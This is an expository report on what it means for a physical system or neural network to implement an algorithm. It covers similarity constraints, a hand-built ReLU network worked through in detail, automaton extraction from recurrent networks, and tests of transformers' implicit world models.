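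A chip built only to compute the hash function used in Bitcoin mining is highly enbrained because each step has its own circuit, whereas an ordinary processor is not because it uses the same few registers for almost everything. The drinks machine with one lever scores well because the lever always records the money held. The mixed machine scores lower because two different parts record it.

Derek Shiller suggests that requiring enbrainment might help against triviality arguments, since it rules out assembling the parts of an algorithm from arbitrary pieces. He also notes that naturalness and enbrainment both come in degrees, which makes it awkward to base a yes-or-no relation like implementation on either.

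His proposal also shows that the word "physical" is ambiguous when applied to networks. A hidden unit has a fixed place in a network's design, but a graphics processor may compute its value on different circuits at different times. The chips that run most networks are therefore not enbrained in his sense. Researchers who compare activations are comparing numbers, which are already an abstract description of what happens in the chip.

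States with nearly equal activations can be stored as very different patterns of charge in a memory chip, and states with very different activations can be stored as nearly identical patterns. For example, in the common 32-bit format for storing numbers, the number just below 4 is about 3.9999998, and its stored pattern differs from that of 4 in 24 of the 32 bits. The patterns for 4 and 8 differ in only two bits.

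### Different materials and ageing parts

The similarity requirement seems to conflict with multiple realizability, since brains and silicon chips differ on almost any measure. The usual reply is that the requirement only compares states within one system. Schiller extends it only to systems that are physically very similar. If it applied to all systems, it would imply that working logic gates made of different materials are not equivalent, and he thinks this would need much more argument.

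That reply leaves a conflict inside single systems, such as the mixed drinks machine or the nervous system that Horgan described, but a weaker use of similarity avoids it by treating physical likeness within a system only as evidence of shared function. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, imagine someone trying to work out the rules of chess by watching people play. The pieces in the front row are all the same size and shape, which is a good clue that they move in the same way. In a game played with coconuts the clue would be missing, but the coconuts could still be pawns, because physical likeness isn't part of what makes a piece a pawn.

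On this view, a researcher can learn something from finding that activation states resemble each other, and need not reject a grouping whose members don't. But the view doesn't answer the triviality arguments, which concern what makes it true that a system implements an algorithm. Evidence can help us identify the algorithm only if there is already a fact about which one the system implements.

Ageing raises a similar difficulty. Schiller compares an ageing system to a jigsaw puzzle that slowly absorbs water. If all the pieces swell together, they still fit, but a swollen piece may not fit among dry ones. A state of a young brain might therefore fail the swapping test against a state of the same brain fifty years later. He replies that ageing alters cognition, so the older brain may be running a different computation. He says a brain that reorganises itself after a stroke may run the same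 computation, but as a new computing system.

This keeps the constraint but creates a problem, because gradual wear has no obvious moment at which one computing system ends and another begins. Each day's states may pass the test against the next day's, long after the first and last days' states have stopped fitting together. Further training would raise the same problem for a network.

### Which respects count

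In *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, Hemmo and Shenker (2022) connect the choice of measure with statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of large systems through their microscopic states. Different microstates can agree in some aspect, such as volume or voltage, which physicists call a macrovariable. Grouping microstates by the value of a macrovariable gives a set of macrostates.

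There are infinitely many such aspects, so the same microstates can be grouped in infinitely many ways. Some groupings yield regular behaviour that people find useful, like the gas laws, and others look cumbersome. According to Hemmo and Shenker, fundamental physics makes neither kind more real. If they are right, requiring grouped states to be alike in some respect excludes almost nothing, because we can define a respect to suit any group.

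This easily happens with the weight of the coins in the drinks machine. Ordinary distance in weight gave the wrong groups, but all fifteen states fall into the right groups if we call two weights similar when their values in cents leave the same remainder after division by 15. Takings of 0 and 15 cents are then similar, as are takings of 5 and 20 cents. But we chose 15 because it is the price of a drink, so the vending automaton is already built into the measure. A test with this measure therefore can't confirm that the machine implements that automaton.

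One solution might be to let the system itself define similarity, by counting only the differences that its later parts respond to. The mechanism that releases the drinks responds to the lever but not to the weight of the coins, so the lever counts. In a network, we would use the weights leading out of a layer to determine which differences count.

Suppose a layer has two hidden units and the output is their sum. The activations [0, 4] and [4, 0] both give 4. If that makes them similar, then similarity is just behavioural equivalence between internal states. A measure that follows later effects this closely adds nothing to grouping by behaviour, so it can't act as an independent check. If we use ordinary distance instead, [0, 4] is much closer to [0, 5] than to [4, 0], even though [0, 5] gives a different output. Measures that ignore later effects may therefore track differences that play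 no part in the computation.

Hemmo and Shenker argue that a system's surroundings can't determine the measure either. Electromagnetic forces connect one aspect of the system to one aspect of its environment, while gravity connects another pair. Treating the first connection as the important one means preferring one aspect of the environment, and appealing to a wider environment to justify that preference raises the same question again. They think this regress stops only if a mental state simply is a certain physical aspect of the brain, because then that aspect is special, and so is whatever it connects to in the world. On this view, a laptop runs a word processor, rather than some other program, relative to the people who use it.

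That solution requires a contested theory of mind that rules out multiple realizability, so few functionalists would accept it. The regress argument is also directed against a very strong requirement, that physics alone single out one computation. Two researchers who disagree about a network don't need to meet that requirement. If they agree on a measure before they look at the activations, the result can still prove one of them wrong, even if physics doesn't single out that measure.

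### Accepting many mappings

Curtis-Trudel builds this kind of prior agreement into his account of implementation. In *Computation in Context*, a system implements a model only relative to a labelling scheme, which groups microstates that are similar in a respect specified beforehand and gives each group a label such as 0 or 1. He borrows a comparison from the logician Gottlob Frege. The same pile of playing cards is 52 if we count cards and one if we count decks, but nobody concludes from this that counting is trivial.

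Putnam's rock implements every automaton that takes no inputs, but it needs a new labelling for each one. Once a labelling is fixed, the rock may or may not behave as a given automaton requires. Curtis-Trudel thinks engineers and scientists usually have good reasons for their labellings. For example, a designer wants a reliable circuit, and a neuroscientist wants groups that fit what is known about neurons. Curtis-Trudel also thinks a labelling is better supported if it predicts behaviour in new situations, which a labelling invented to fit past behaviour may not do.

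He also describes a case that no restriction on grouping can settle. A circuit outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It computes AND if 5 volts means 1, and OR if 0 volts means 1. Both readings group the physical states in the same way, so the states within each group are equally similar under either reading, and only the labels differ.

Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, goes further and keeps the simple mapping account without restrictions. He accepts that a bucket of water implements whatever formal architecture the human mind has, but he denies that implementing it is enough for having a mind, so he doesn't have to conclude that the bucket has one. Geologists have no simple formula for what makes a mass of rock a tectonic plate, and he sees no reason to expect one for minds. He thinks a theory of mind should start from capacities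 such as using language and planning, and the bucket has no such capacities to explain.

*Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time* also describes implementation as something an observer ascribes to a system, not an intrinsic property. It points out that electrical engineers have never felt threatened by liberal mappings.

This is a good defence of computational theories of mind, since it blocks the step from a trivial implementation to a mental state. It is much less useful for deciding whether a network computes 2x + 2 by doubling first or by adding first, because both readings concern the same capacity. Schweizer says that a properly computational account of the mind should specify the formal steps between inputs and outputs. On the simple mapping account, a network can implement many such sequences of steps at once, and choosing among them requires further considerations like those Curtis-Trudel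 builds into the labelling scheme.

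## A small network worked through by hand

These readings of "physically similar" are easiest to try out on a network whose weights someone chose deliberately, because we then know which algorithm it is meant to run. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes one with four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and a single output. The weights, the algorithm and the match between them come from that paper. This report adds the distances, the altered versions of the network and the rival algorithm, all of which readers can check by hand.

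### The task and the weights

The network receives two pairs of items, x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄, and each item is 0 or 1. It should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. Psychologists use a picture version of this task to test abstract thought in children and animals, since it involves comparing two comparisons. According to Geiger and colleagues, chimpanzees and two-year-old children succeed if they first get some help with symbols, while pigeons have not succeeded.

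The algorithm works out whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second pair matches (B₂), then checks whether B₁ and B₂ are the same. The weights are:

```
       W₁                  W₂               W₃

  1  −1   0   0       1  −1   1   0          1
 −1   1   0   0       1  −1   1   0          1
  0   0   1  −1      −1   1   0   1      −0.99
  0   0  −1   1      −1   1   0   1      −0.99
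```

Each row holds the weights that leave one unit, and each column holds the weights that arrive at one unit. There are no added constants, and every unit applies the ReLU. If we write h₁ to h₄ for the activations of the first hidden layer and g₁ to g₄ for those of the second, the matrices amount to this:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)
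- g₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) and g₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
- g₃ = h₁ + h₂ and g₄ = h₃ + h₄
- y = max(0, g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

An output of 0 means "yes", and anything above 0 means "no". One example of each case is enough to check the weights:

| Input | Case | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | Both pairs match | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | Yes |
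| 1, 0, 1, 1 | Only the first pair differs | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | No |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | Only the second pair differs | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | No |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | Both pairs differ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | Yes |

In the last row, the total before the ReLU is −1.98, which the ReLU turns into 0. The example simplifies a larger network in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling, Zur and colleagues, 2025), and that network's output formula subtracts both terms. At least one copy of the paper's text has +0.99 instead of −0.99 in both places in W₃. With those weights, the last row would give 1.98 and a wrong "no".

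If −0.99 were replaced with −1, the output would be 0 for every input, so the network would always answer "yes". With −0.99, a total of 0.01 is left over when only one pair differs. If the items could be any numbers, the network would make mistakes whenever both pairs differed and one difference was more than 199 times the other, but this can't happen here because every item is 0 or 1.

### Two ways of being different

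The units h₁ and h₂ deal with the first pair and ignore the second.

| x₁, x₂ | Pair | (h₁, h₂) | h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Same | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1, 1 | Same | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1, 0 | Different | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0, 1 | Different | (0, 1) | 1 |

In this part of the network, the macrostate "same" contains one microstate and "different" contains two. These are the states that would have to satisfy a similarity requirement.

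By ordinary distance, the two "different" states, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are √2, or about 1.41, apart, but each is only 1 away from the "same" state, (0, 0). Any cut-off loose enough to group the two "different" states therefore also admits the "same" state. A cut-off between 1 and 1.41 links both "different" states to the "same" state but not to each other. If we use another measure, for example the largest difference in any one unit, all three states are equally far apart, and distance gives no reason to prefer any grouping. So if grouped states must be close together, this network does not implement the algorithm that its designers built into it.

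The sum h₁ + h₂ separates the states correctly. It is a good choice because the first two rows of W₂ are identical, so h₁ and h₂ affect the second hidden layer only through their sum. For any given values of the second pair, (1, 0) and (0, 1) lead to the same values of g₁, g₂, g₃ and g₄.

A weaker reading of similarity requires only linear separability, meaning that a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) can divide one group of states from the other. The intended grouping passes, since the line h₁ + h₂ = 0.5 puts (0, 0) on one side and both "different" states on the other. The wrong groupings also pass, since the line h₁ = 0.5 separates (1, 0) from the other two states and the line h₂ = 0.5 separates (0, 1) from the other two. In general, if three points don't lie on one line, a straight line can divide any one of them from the other two.

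Geiger and colleagues count the first pair as the same if h₁ equals h₂, rather than using the sum. The two rules agree for every input but not for every conceivable activation. If somebody set both units to 1 by hand, their rule would classify the pair as the same, while the rest of the network would respond as it does to a pair that differs. No input produces the state (1, 1), because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive, and their definition of implementation excludes such states.

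Leaving states out is harmless here but can be risky if new inputs might produce them. The LessWrong post *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* gives an example of a reading that fits perfectly on the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) but attributes the output to the wrong input variable, so it makes a false prediction whenever the two inputs differ.

### Grouping by the final answer

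The first hidden layer can be in nine states, because the three possible states for one pair combine with the three for the other. Five of the nine lead to "yes" and four to "no", so grouping whole states of the layer by the network's final answer gives two sets. The "yes" set contains (0, 0, 0, 0), which occurs when both pairs match, and the four states that occur when both pairs differ. The algorithm distinguishes these two cases, because B₁ and B₂ are both true in one and both false in the other.

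We can tell them apart by changing the state of one pair alone. Suppose both pairs differ, so that the layer is in (1, 0, 1, 0), and we replace the first pair's activations with (0, 0). The layer is now in (0, 0, 1, 0), and the answer changes to "no". If both pairs match and we make the same replacement, nothing changes and the answer is still "yes". The full set of results for the first pair is:

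| First pair's activations | Answer if the second pair matches | Answer if the second pair differs |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Yes | No |
| (1, 0) | No | Yes |
| (0, 1) | No | Yes |

The rows for (1, 0) and (0, 1) are identical, and the row for (0, 0) is the opposite. So we can recover the intended grouping from behaviour, provided that we group the states of a part and vary the rest of the layer. All nine combinations also occur on ordinary inputs, so this network easily meets Chalmers's strict condition that the states of separate parts must work in every combination.

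Linear separability also works better as a test on the whole layer than it did on one pair. No flat boundary can divide the "yes" states from the "no" states in the first hidden layer. Suppose we score each state by a weighted sum of its activations. The scores of (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0) then have the same total as the scores of (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The first two states are both "yes" and the last two are both "no", so the "yes" states cannot all score above a threshold while the "no" states all score below it. This layer's activations fully determine the final answer, but it cannot yet be read from them linearly.

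### A rival way of pairing the items

When every item is 0 or 1, the network answers "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even. Other algorithms give the same outputs, including one that pairs the items differently, comparing x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, then checking whether the two results are the same. No test on these sixteen inputs can distinguish this rival from the intended algorithm, but adding a third kind of item would. For the input 0, 1, 0, 2, both intended pairs differ, so the answer should be "yes", but the rival finds one match and one difference and answers "no".

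We don't need a third item if we can look at the activations. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both put the first hidden layer in the state (0, 0, 0, 0). Both of the rival algorithm's comparisons find a match on the first input, and neither does on the second, so the same microstate would have to belong to two macrostates at once. The second hidden layer has the same problem because it depends only on the first. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* notes more generally that a proposed match does not hold if two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the algorithm's variable.

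This objection settles a dispute about the network's algorithm without appealing to similarity. It works because the first layer discards information that the rival algorithm requires. It would not apply to a network that kept a record of every item.

### Rescaling and reordering the units

We have computed the distances so far from one choice of weights. Suppose we multiply the first hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The first column of W₁ becomes 10, −10, 0, 0, and the first row of W₂ becomes 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0. As with network A, this leaves the output unchanged for every input.

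| States compared | Original distance | Distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and "same" | 1 | 10 |
| (0, 1) and "same" | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.41 | 10.05 |

The state that was (1, 0) is now (10, 0). The line 0.1h₁ + h₂ = 0.5 still separates "same" from "different", so the states are still linearly separable. The second hidden layer now weights h₁ by 0.1, so it still receives identical values from the two "different" states.

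In the general rule from *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), every hidden unit has its own positive factor, and each weight is multiplied by the factor of the unit it enters and divided by the factor of the unit it leaves. Our network has eight hidden units, so we can choose eight factors freely. Distances in the hidden layers can therefore be almost any size, but no choice of factors lets us group the first pair's states correctly by closeness. If the two units have factors a and b, the "different" states lie at distances a and b from (0, 0), in perpendicular directions. The distance between them is √(a² + b²), which is always larger than both a and b.

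We can also reorder the units of a layer, as long as their weights move with them. If we exchange the first and second hidden units, an input that used to produce (1, 0) produces (0, 1), and the reverse. Distances between the network's own states stay the same. But if we compare the old and new networks unit by unit, their states for the input 1, 0 are 1.41 apart, although the computation hasn't changed. If we exchange the second and third units instead, the first pair's state is spread over the first and third units. The two hidden layers together allow 576 orderings, so which units hold a variable depends on how we number them.

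*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) studies conditions under which a network's function determines its weights, apart from reordering and rescaling. Where such conditions hold, two networks of the same design that compute the same function must go through the same steps, differing at most in scale and order. People who disagree about the algorithm would then be interpreting essentially the same weights differently. But the two networks must agree over a continuous range of inputs, which is much more demanding than agreeing on sixteen inputs.

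The conditions don't always hold. According to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), every design includes some networks that allow only reordering and rescaling, but other networks allow further changes. Our hand-built network allows further changes because the units g₃ and g₄ have the same outgoing weight and the totals they receive are never negative. We can therefore let g₃ carry h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ and set g₄ to zero without changing the output for any input. In the second hidden layer, this increases the distance between the two "yes" states from 1.41 to 2 and reduces the distance between the two "no" states from 2 to 1.41.

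### Idle units and chosen directions

Larger changes are possible if we can add units. For networks with one hidden layer, *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that a broad class of function-preserving weight changes can alter the activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling units, or by reversing one of these steps.

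Adding a unit with outgoing weights of zero has no effect on the rest of the network, but it can change how the states in both macrostates are grouped by closeness. Suppose we add one to the first hidden layer with the activation max(0, 2x₁ + 2x₂). Its value is 0 for the pair 0, 0, 2 for both pairs that differ, and 4 for the pair 1, 1. The two "different" states are still 1.41 apart, but each is now about 2.24 from either "same" state, so grouping by closeness now puts the "different" states together. The two "same" states used to be identical but are now 4 apart, so they end up in separate groups.

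Idle units also make the rival pairing possible again. If four of them copy the four items, every input produces its own microstate in the first hidden layer, so we can consistently sort those microstates by whether x₁ matches x₃. The copies play the role of Chalmers's recorder. To show that they are idle, we have to change them and check that the network's answer stays the same.

Theiss and colleagues found that such effects can be large. They compared networks by their representational similarity matrices, tables that record how alike a layer's activations are for each pair of inputs and that neuroscientists use to compare brains with networks. Networks that computed exactly the same function could have almost uncorrelated tables, and networks that computed different functions could have very similar ones. They also trained networks with just two hidden units to report whether two items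 differ, as h₁ and h₂ do. Training produced six distinct networks in two families, which agreed on the task but computed different functions overall. Networks from opposite families had almost uncorrelated tables. Reordering the units never affects these tables, but rescaling does.

In networks without a ReLU, the hidden activations can vary even more while the output stays the same. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies two-layer linear networks, where one can rotate or stretch the hidden activations in any reversible way and adjust the outgoing weights to undo the change. The paper shows a network that solves its task perfectly while its hidden activations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant.

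One response is to choose a standard version of each network. Both papers show that choosing weights that are as small as possible in total makes the similarity table unique under certain conditions. Braun and colleagues also found that networks have much less freedom in their hidden activations if their outputs change little under small random changes to the weights. These are reasonable ways to make a distance well defined without depending on which algorithm a researcher prefers. But choosing the scales of h₁ and h₂ by such a rule would still leave the three states of the first pair at the corners of a right-angled triangle, with the two "different" states farthest apart.

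We can also keep the network as it is and measure its activations along different directions. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on a version of this task, no sets of units matched B₁ and B₂ directly, but the network did match them after a rotation of its activations. In the hand-built network, rotating the first pair's activations by 45 degrees gives the coordinates p = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and q = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. The "same" state has p = 0 and both "different" states have p ≈ 0.71, so the states in each group are identical along p. But a rotation preserves every distance, so the improvement comes entirely from ignoring q, which we do because the next layer does not respond to it.

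### Physical likeness or behaviour one step ahead

The readings of similarity now compare as follows for the first pair:

| Reading | What it groups | Reordering and rescaling | Idle units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | "Same" with either "different" state | Rescaling changes the distances | Can change which states are nearest |
| Linear separability | Allows the right grouping and two wrong ones | No effect | Can make more groupings pass |
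| Same effect on the next layer | The two "different" states | No effect | Can divide the group |
| Same effect on the answer, whatever the other pair's state | The two "different" states | No effect | No effect |

How close two internal states are depends on the choice of coordinates, unless there is a reason to prefer particular ones. Linear separability shows how easily a later layer can use a distinction, but we can't use it to choose between groupings that are both linearly separable. That leaves the states' effect on the next layer as the best candidate for a similarity that is part of the computation.

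It is arguably physical, since we can read it from two identical rows of W₂ without running the network, and it concerns particular units and connections. It is also finer than the final answer, because the second hidden layer is in one state when both pairs match and another when both differ.

Even so, it is a claim about what the two states do. The drinks machine with a lever and an electric charge would pass the same test if the lever and the charge acted on the release mechanism in the same way. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are grouped together because they have the same later effects, as are the activations [0, 4] and [4, 0], which share only their sum. This is behavioural equivalence between the states of a part, judged by the next layer's activations instead of the output.

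Another change to the weights makes this clearer. Now that g₃ does the work of g₄, we can make g₄ copy h₁ and set its outgoing weight to zero. The network keeps the same design and gives the same output for every input, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) now have different effects on the second hidden layer. If we count that difference, the network has two states for the first pair instead of one, much as the drinks machine had four states when we counted the top coin in its cash box. If we ignore it because it never affects the answer, we are again grouping states by their effect on the answer.

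## State machines extracted from recurrent networks

A recurrent network resembles a machine table because it reuses the same weights at every step. Each new item in a sequence takes the hidden activations from one microstate to another. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to recover finite tables from these networks, some by grouping activations that lie close together and others by grouping sequences that have the same consequences.

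### Histories with the same future

The finite automata in this work usually only accept or reject sequences. Each has a starting state and a set of accepting states, and it accepts a sequence that takes it from the starting state to an accepting state. A set of sequences is a regular language if some finite automaton accepts exactly those sequences.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, links these states to behaviour. Two sequences are equivalent if adding the same continuation to both always gives the same answer. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a language is regular exactly when its sequences fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and that the smallest automaton for it has one state per class.

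We can try this on parity, the task of reporting whether a sequence has contained an even or an odd number of 1s so far.

| Sequence so far | Add nothing | Add 0 | Add 1 | Add 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Even | Even | Odd | Even |
| 11 | Even | Even | Odd | Even |
| 1 | Odd | Odd | Even | Odd |
| 100 | Odd | Odd | Even | Odd |

The first two rows are identical, and so are the last two. More columns would not change this, since a continuation affects the answer only through its number of 1s. The smallest automaton therefore has two states. It changes state at every 1 and stays in the same state at every 0.

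A recurrent network can solve parity while using more than the two states the task needs. Suppose a network has two hidden units and starts at (1, 0). Each 1 moves this point a quarter turn around the origin, each 0 leaves it in place, and the output is max(0, h₁) + max(0, −h₁), where 1 means "even" and 0 means "odd". Successive 1s take the network through (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so it counts the 1s modulo 4. The two "even" states are 2 apart, but each is only 1.41 from either "odd" state. Grouping by future behaviour puts the two "even" states together, whereas any distance cut-off large enough to group them would also include the "odd" states.

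### Dividing up the activations

In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) noticed that the activations of trained networks tend to cluster, and guessed that the clusters were the states of an automaton. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Divide the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. With N units, this gives q^N cells.
2. Start in the cell that contains the network's initial state, feed in each symbol, and note which cell the network enters.
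3. Treat each new cell as a new state, and continue from the first activation vector that reached it. If the search has visited the cell before, just record the transition.
4. Stop when no new cells appear. A state is accepting if the network's output unit is above 0.5 there.
5. Merge any states that no continuation can tell apart.

In their worked example, a network with two units learns to reject sequences with three 0s in a row. With q = 3 there are nine cells, and the search visits six of them. Merging reduces these six to the smallest automaton for the rule, which has four states.

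The last step groups states by behaviour, so closeness only determines the candidate states. With q = 3, the search finds the quarter-turn network's four states, and the last step merges them into two, which removes the evidence that the network counts in fours. With q = 2, if we assign zero to the upper interval, (1, 0) and (0, 1) share a cell, and the search returns a single state that always outputs "even".

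Omlin and Giles also found that the result depends on q. They trained networks with eight hidden units on strings that a random ten-state automaton had labelled. From one trained network they extracted different automata with q = 3, q = 6 and q = 8. All three classified every training string correctly, but two of them made mistakes on other strings. They recommended choosing the smallest automaton that fits the training data. On random strings of length 1,000, the average error rates were:

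| Training strings | Network | Smallest fitting automaton | Other fitting automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.59% | 0.02% | 4.41% |
| 300 | 25.89% | 12.39% | 24.93% |
| 50 | 60.24% | 41.70% | 40.97% |

With enough training data, the smallest automaton is much more accurate than the network it was extracted from. This achieves the original aim of learning the language, but the automaton fails as a description of the network. Because it is almost always right, it must disagree with the network wherever the network is wrong. In the top row, they disagree on more than 4% of strings.

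### Kolen's objections

John Kolen's *Fool's Gold* criticized this kind of extraction while it was still new, on the grounds that states with nearby activations need not have the same future outputs. Kolen describes a network with three hidden units that outputs A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. He started it from a thousand points within 0.01 of each other. They moved together at first, but by the seventh step some gave A and others B, and after fifty steps they had spread through the whole region that the network can occupy. Smaller cells only delay the split, and a researcher who follows one vector per cell, as in step 3 above, would never see it.

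The quarter-turn network, by contrast, preserves distances, so states that start close together stay equally close. Researchers can measure whether a trained network pulls nearby states apart.

Kolen also objects that the observer's choice of regions determines what kind of machine appears. For example, we can watch a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel and, at regular intervals, write "l" if the dot is on the left and "r" if it is on the right. This gives runs of r's followed by runs of l's of nearly equal length. If we collect such records from wheels of many speeds, no finite automaton can recognise the resulting language, because it would have to match two counts of any size. If we divide the same wheels into three regions instead, there are three counts to match, which requires a still more powerful kind of machine.

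The example is weaker than it appears because its complexity comes from pooling many wheels. At a fixed sampling rate, a single wheel produces at most three kinds of run with two regions and at most seven with three regions. The three automata that Omlin and Giles extracted from one network support Kolen's point more directly.

Some researchers responded by changing the networks. Zeng and colleagues replaced the smooth activation function with a step function, so that only a fixed set of activation vectors could occur. Das and Mozer made the network form clusters during training. Kolen replied that the step-function approach clusters states only in the way a digital circuit does, and that good algorithms for learning regular languages already existed. He made an exception for engineers who train a network only to obtain an automaton and then discard the network, since they need not care how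 it worked.

### Asking the network questions

One of the algorithms Kolen had in mind was Dana Angluin's L\* (1987), which learns an automaton from a teacher's answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the language contains a particular sequence. An equivalence query proposes a whole automaton, and the teacher returns a counterexample if it is wrong. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav used a trained network as the teacher.

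On parity, L\* begins with the empty sequence, which the network classifies as "even". It then tries 0, which is also "even" and so is provisionally assigned to the same state, and 1, which is "odd" and needs a new state. Next, 10 is "odd" and 11 is "even", so both lead to existing states. Every state now has a transition for each symbol, and L\* constructs a two-state automaton. If there is a counterexample, L\* adds a continuation from it to its list of tests and splits any state containing sequences for which the network gives different outputs once that continuation is appended. L\* therefore applies the Myhill-Nerode definition using a growing list of continuations rather than all possible ones.

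We can answer membership queries by running the network. Equivalence queries would require checking infinitely many sequences, so Weiss and colleagues approximate them, and this step does use the network's activations. They divide the network's state space into regions, build a rough second automaton from these, and compare it with the one L\* proposes. When the two disagree on a sequence, the network's output for that sequence shows which is wrong. If L\*'s automaton is wrong, the sequence goes back to L\* as a counterexample; otherwise, a small classifier splits the faulty region in two.

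Regions in activation space therefore only guide the search for counterexamples. Each state of the final automaton exists because the network responds differently to some actual sequences, so an unlucky division of the space cannot create states. It can still end the search too early, and in one experiment the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

The method worked well on simple languages. Weiss and colleagues tested it on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages of 0s and 1s, and it recovered every one in under two seconds. They also trained 54 networks on random automata, and in 36 cases the extraction ended with exactly the language the network had been trained on. For comparison, they tried Omlin and Giles's method with q = 2, which divides the range of each hidden unit in two and so creates 2⁵⁰ cells for even the smallest of these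 networks. After 1,000 seconds, this search was unfinished and had often produced more than 60,000 states.

L\* extraction did less well when the network had learned something else. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples, but extraction soon revealed that it also accepted "25.net". The extracted automaton grew to 134 states, classified the training examples almost at random, and was still growing when time ran out. Extraction failed more predictably on networks trained on balanced brackets. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting, but each counterexample let the L\* automaton handle one more level, up to eight. Grouping the activations into as many as 100 clusters gave automata that almost handled three levels.

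*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) also recovered all the Tomita languages, by merging states. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends extraction to inputs with very many or infinitely many possible values, such as lists of decimal numbers.

None of this shows which steps the network takes. L\* always builds the smallest automaton that fits its evidence, so it gives the same two states for the quarter-turn network as for a network that stores only one bit. The algorithm in Jacobsson, Frank and Federici's *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing* extracts state machines without using a network's weights or layout. From a successful extraction of this kind, we can conclude that the network behaves as the automaton does, at least on sequences like those tested,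 but not that its parts correspond to the automaton's states.

### When activations merge

To say more than that, we have to find the automaton's states in the activations. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) did this for parity in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*. They trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on every sequence of up to ten symbols and repeatedly extracted an automaton during training. They treated two sequences as leading to the same state only if the network produced the same activation vector for both.

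The automaton first grew into a tree, with different states for different sequences. At that stage the network resembled Chalmers's recorder, and answered correctly for the training sequences but not for longer ones. Around the time the training error reached zero, the activation vectors began to merge. Once the automaton became finite, the network answered correctly for sequences of every length tested, up to 10,000 symbols.

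A behavioural test on sequences of up to ten symbols could not distinguish the tree from the finished automaton, because both give the right answers at those lengths. The activations do distinguish them, and they also explain why the network handles longer sequences. If two sequences lead to exactly the same vector, the network will treat them alike under every continuation, including untested ones, whereas a behavioural test can only sample continuations. This guarantee is the main benefit when the two ways of grouping agree, but it requires identical vectors. Vectors that are merely close could still separate later, as in Kolen's network.

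Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity. If two nearby vectors should lead to the same outputs, training can sometimes reduce the error fastest by moving them together. Their theory predicts that vectors merge only if their sequences require the same output after every continuation in the training data. All 103,460 pairs that merged met this condition. However, some short sequences that are equivalent for the task kept separate vectors. The automaton in the activations can therefore have more states than the task needs, and L\* would not show the extra ones.

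### Routes through Manhattan

Transformers make the comparison harder because they have no single vector that carries all the information about earlier inputs from one step to the next. At each step, a transformer can use activations from every earlier position. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested transformers by their outputs alone, using the Myhill-Nerode classes of a known automaton.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" tests transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The true automaton is the street map, with 4,580 intersections, and its state is the current intersection together with the destination. One test takes two routes that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. A second test takes two routes that lead to different states and checks whether the model recognises the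 continuations that are possible from one but not from the other.

These continuations often have to be long. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players fill a seven-column grid and may choose any column with space left. If the columns are tall, a model that picks columns at random will almost always make a legal move. Only a sequence long enough to fill a column can show that the model does not track how many pieces each column holds.

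| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same state, same continuations | Different states told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

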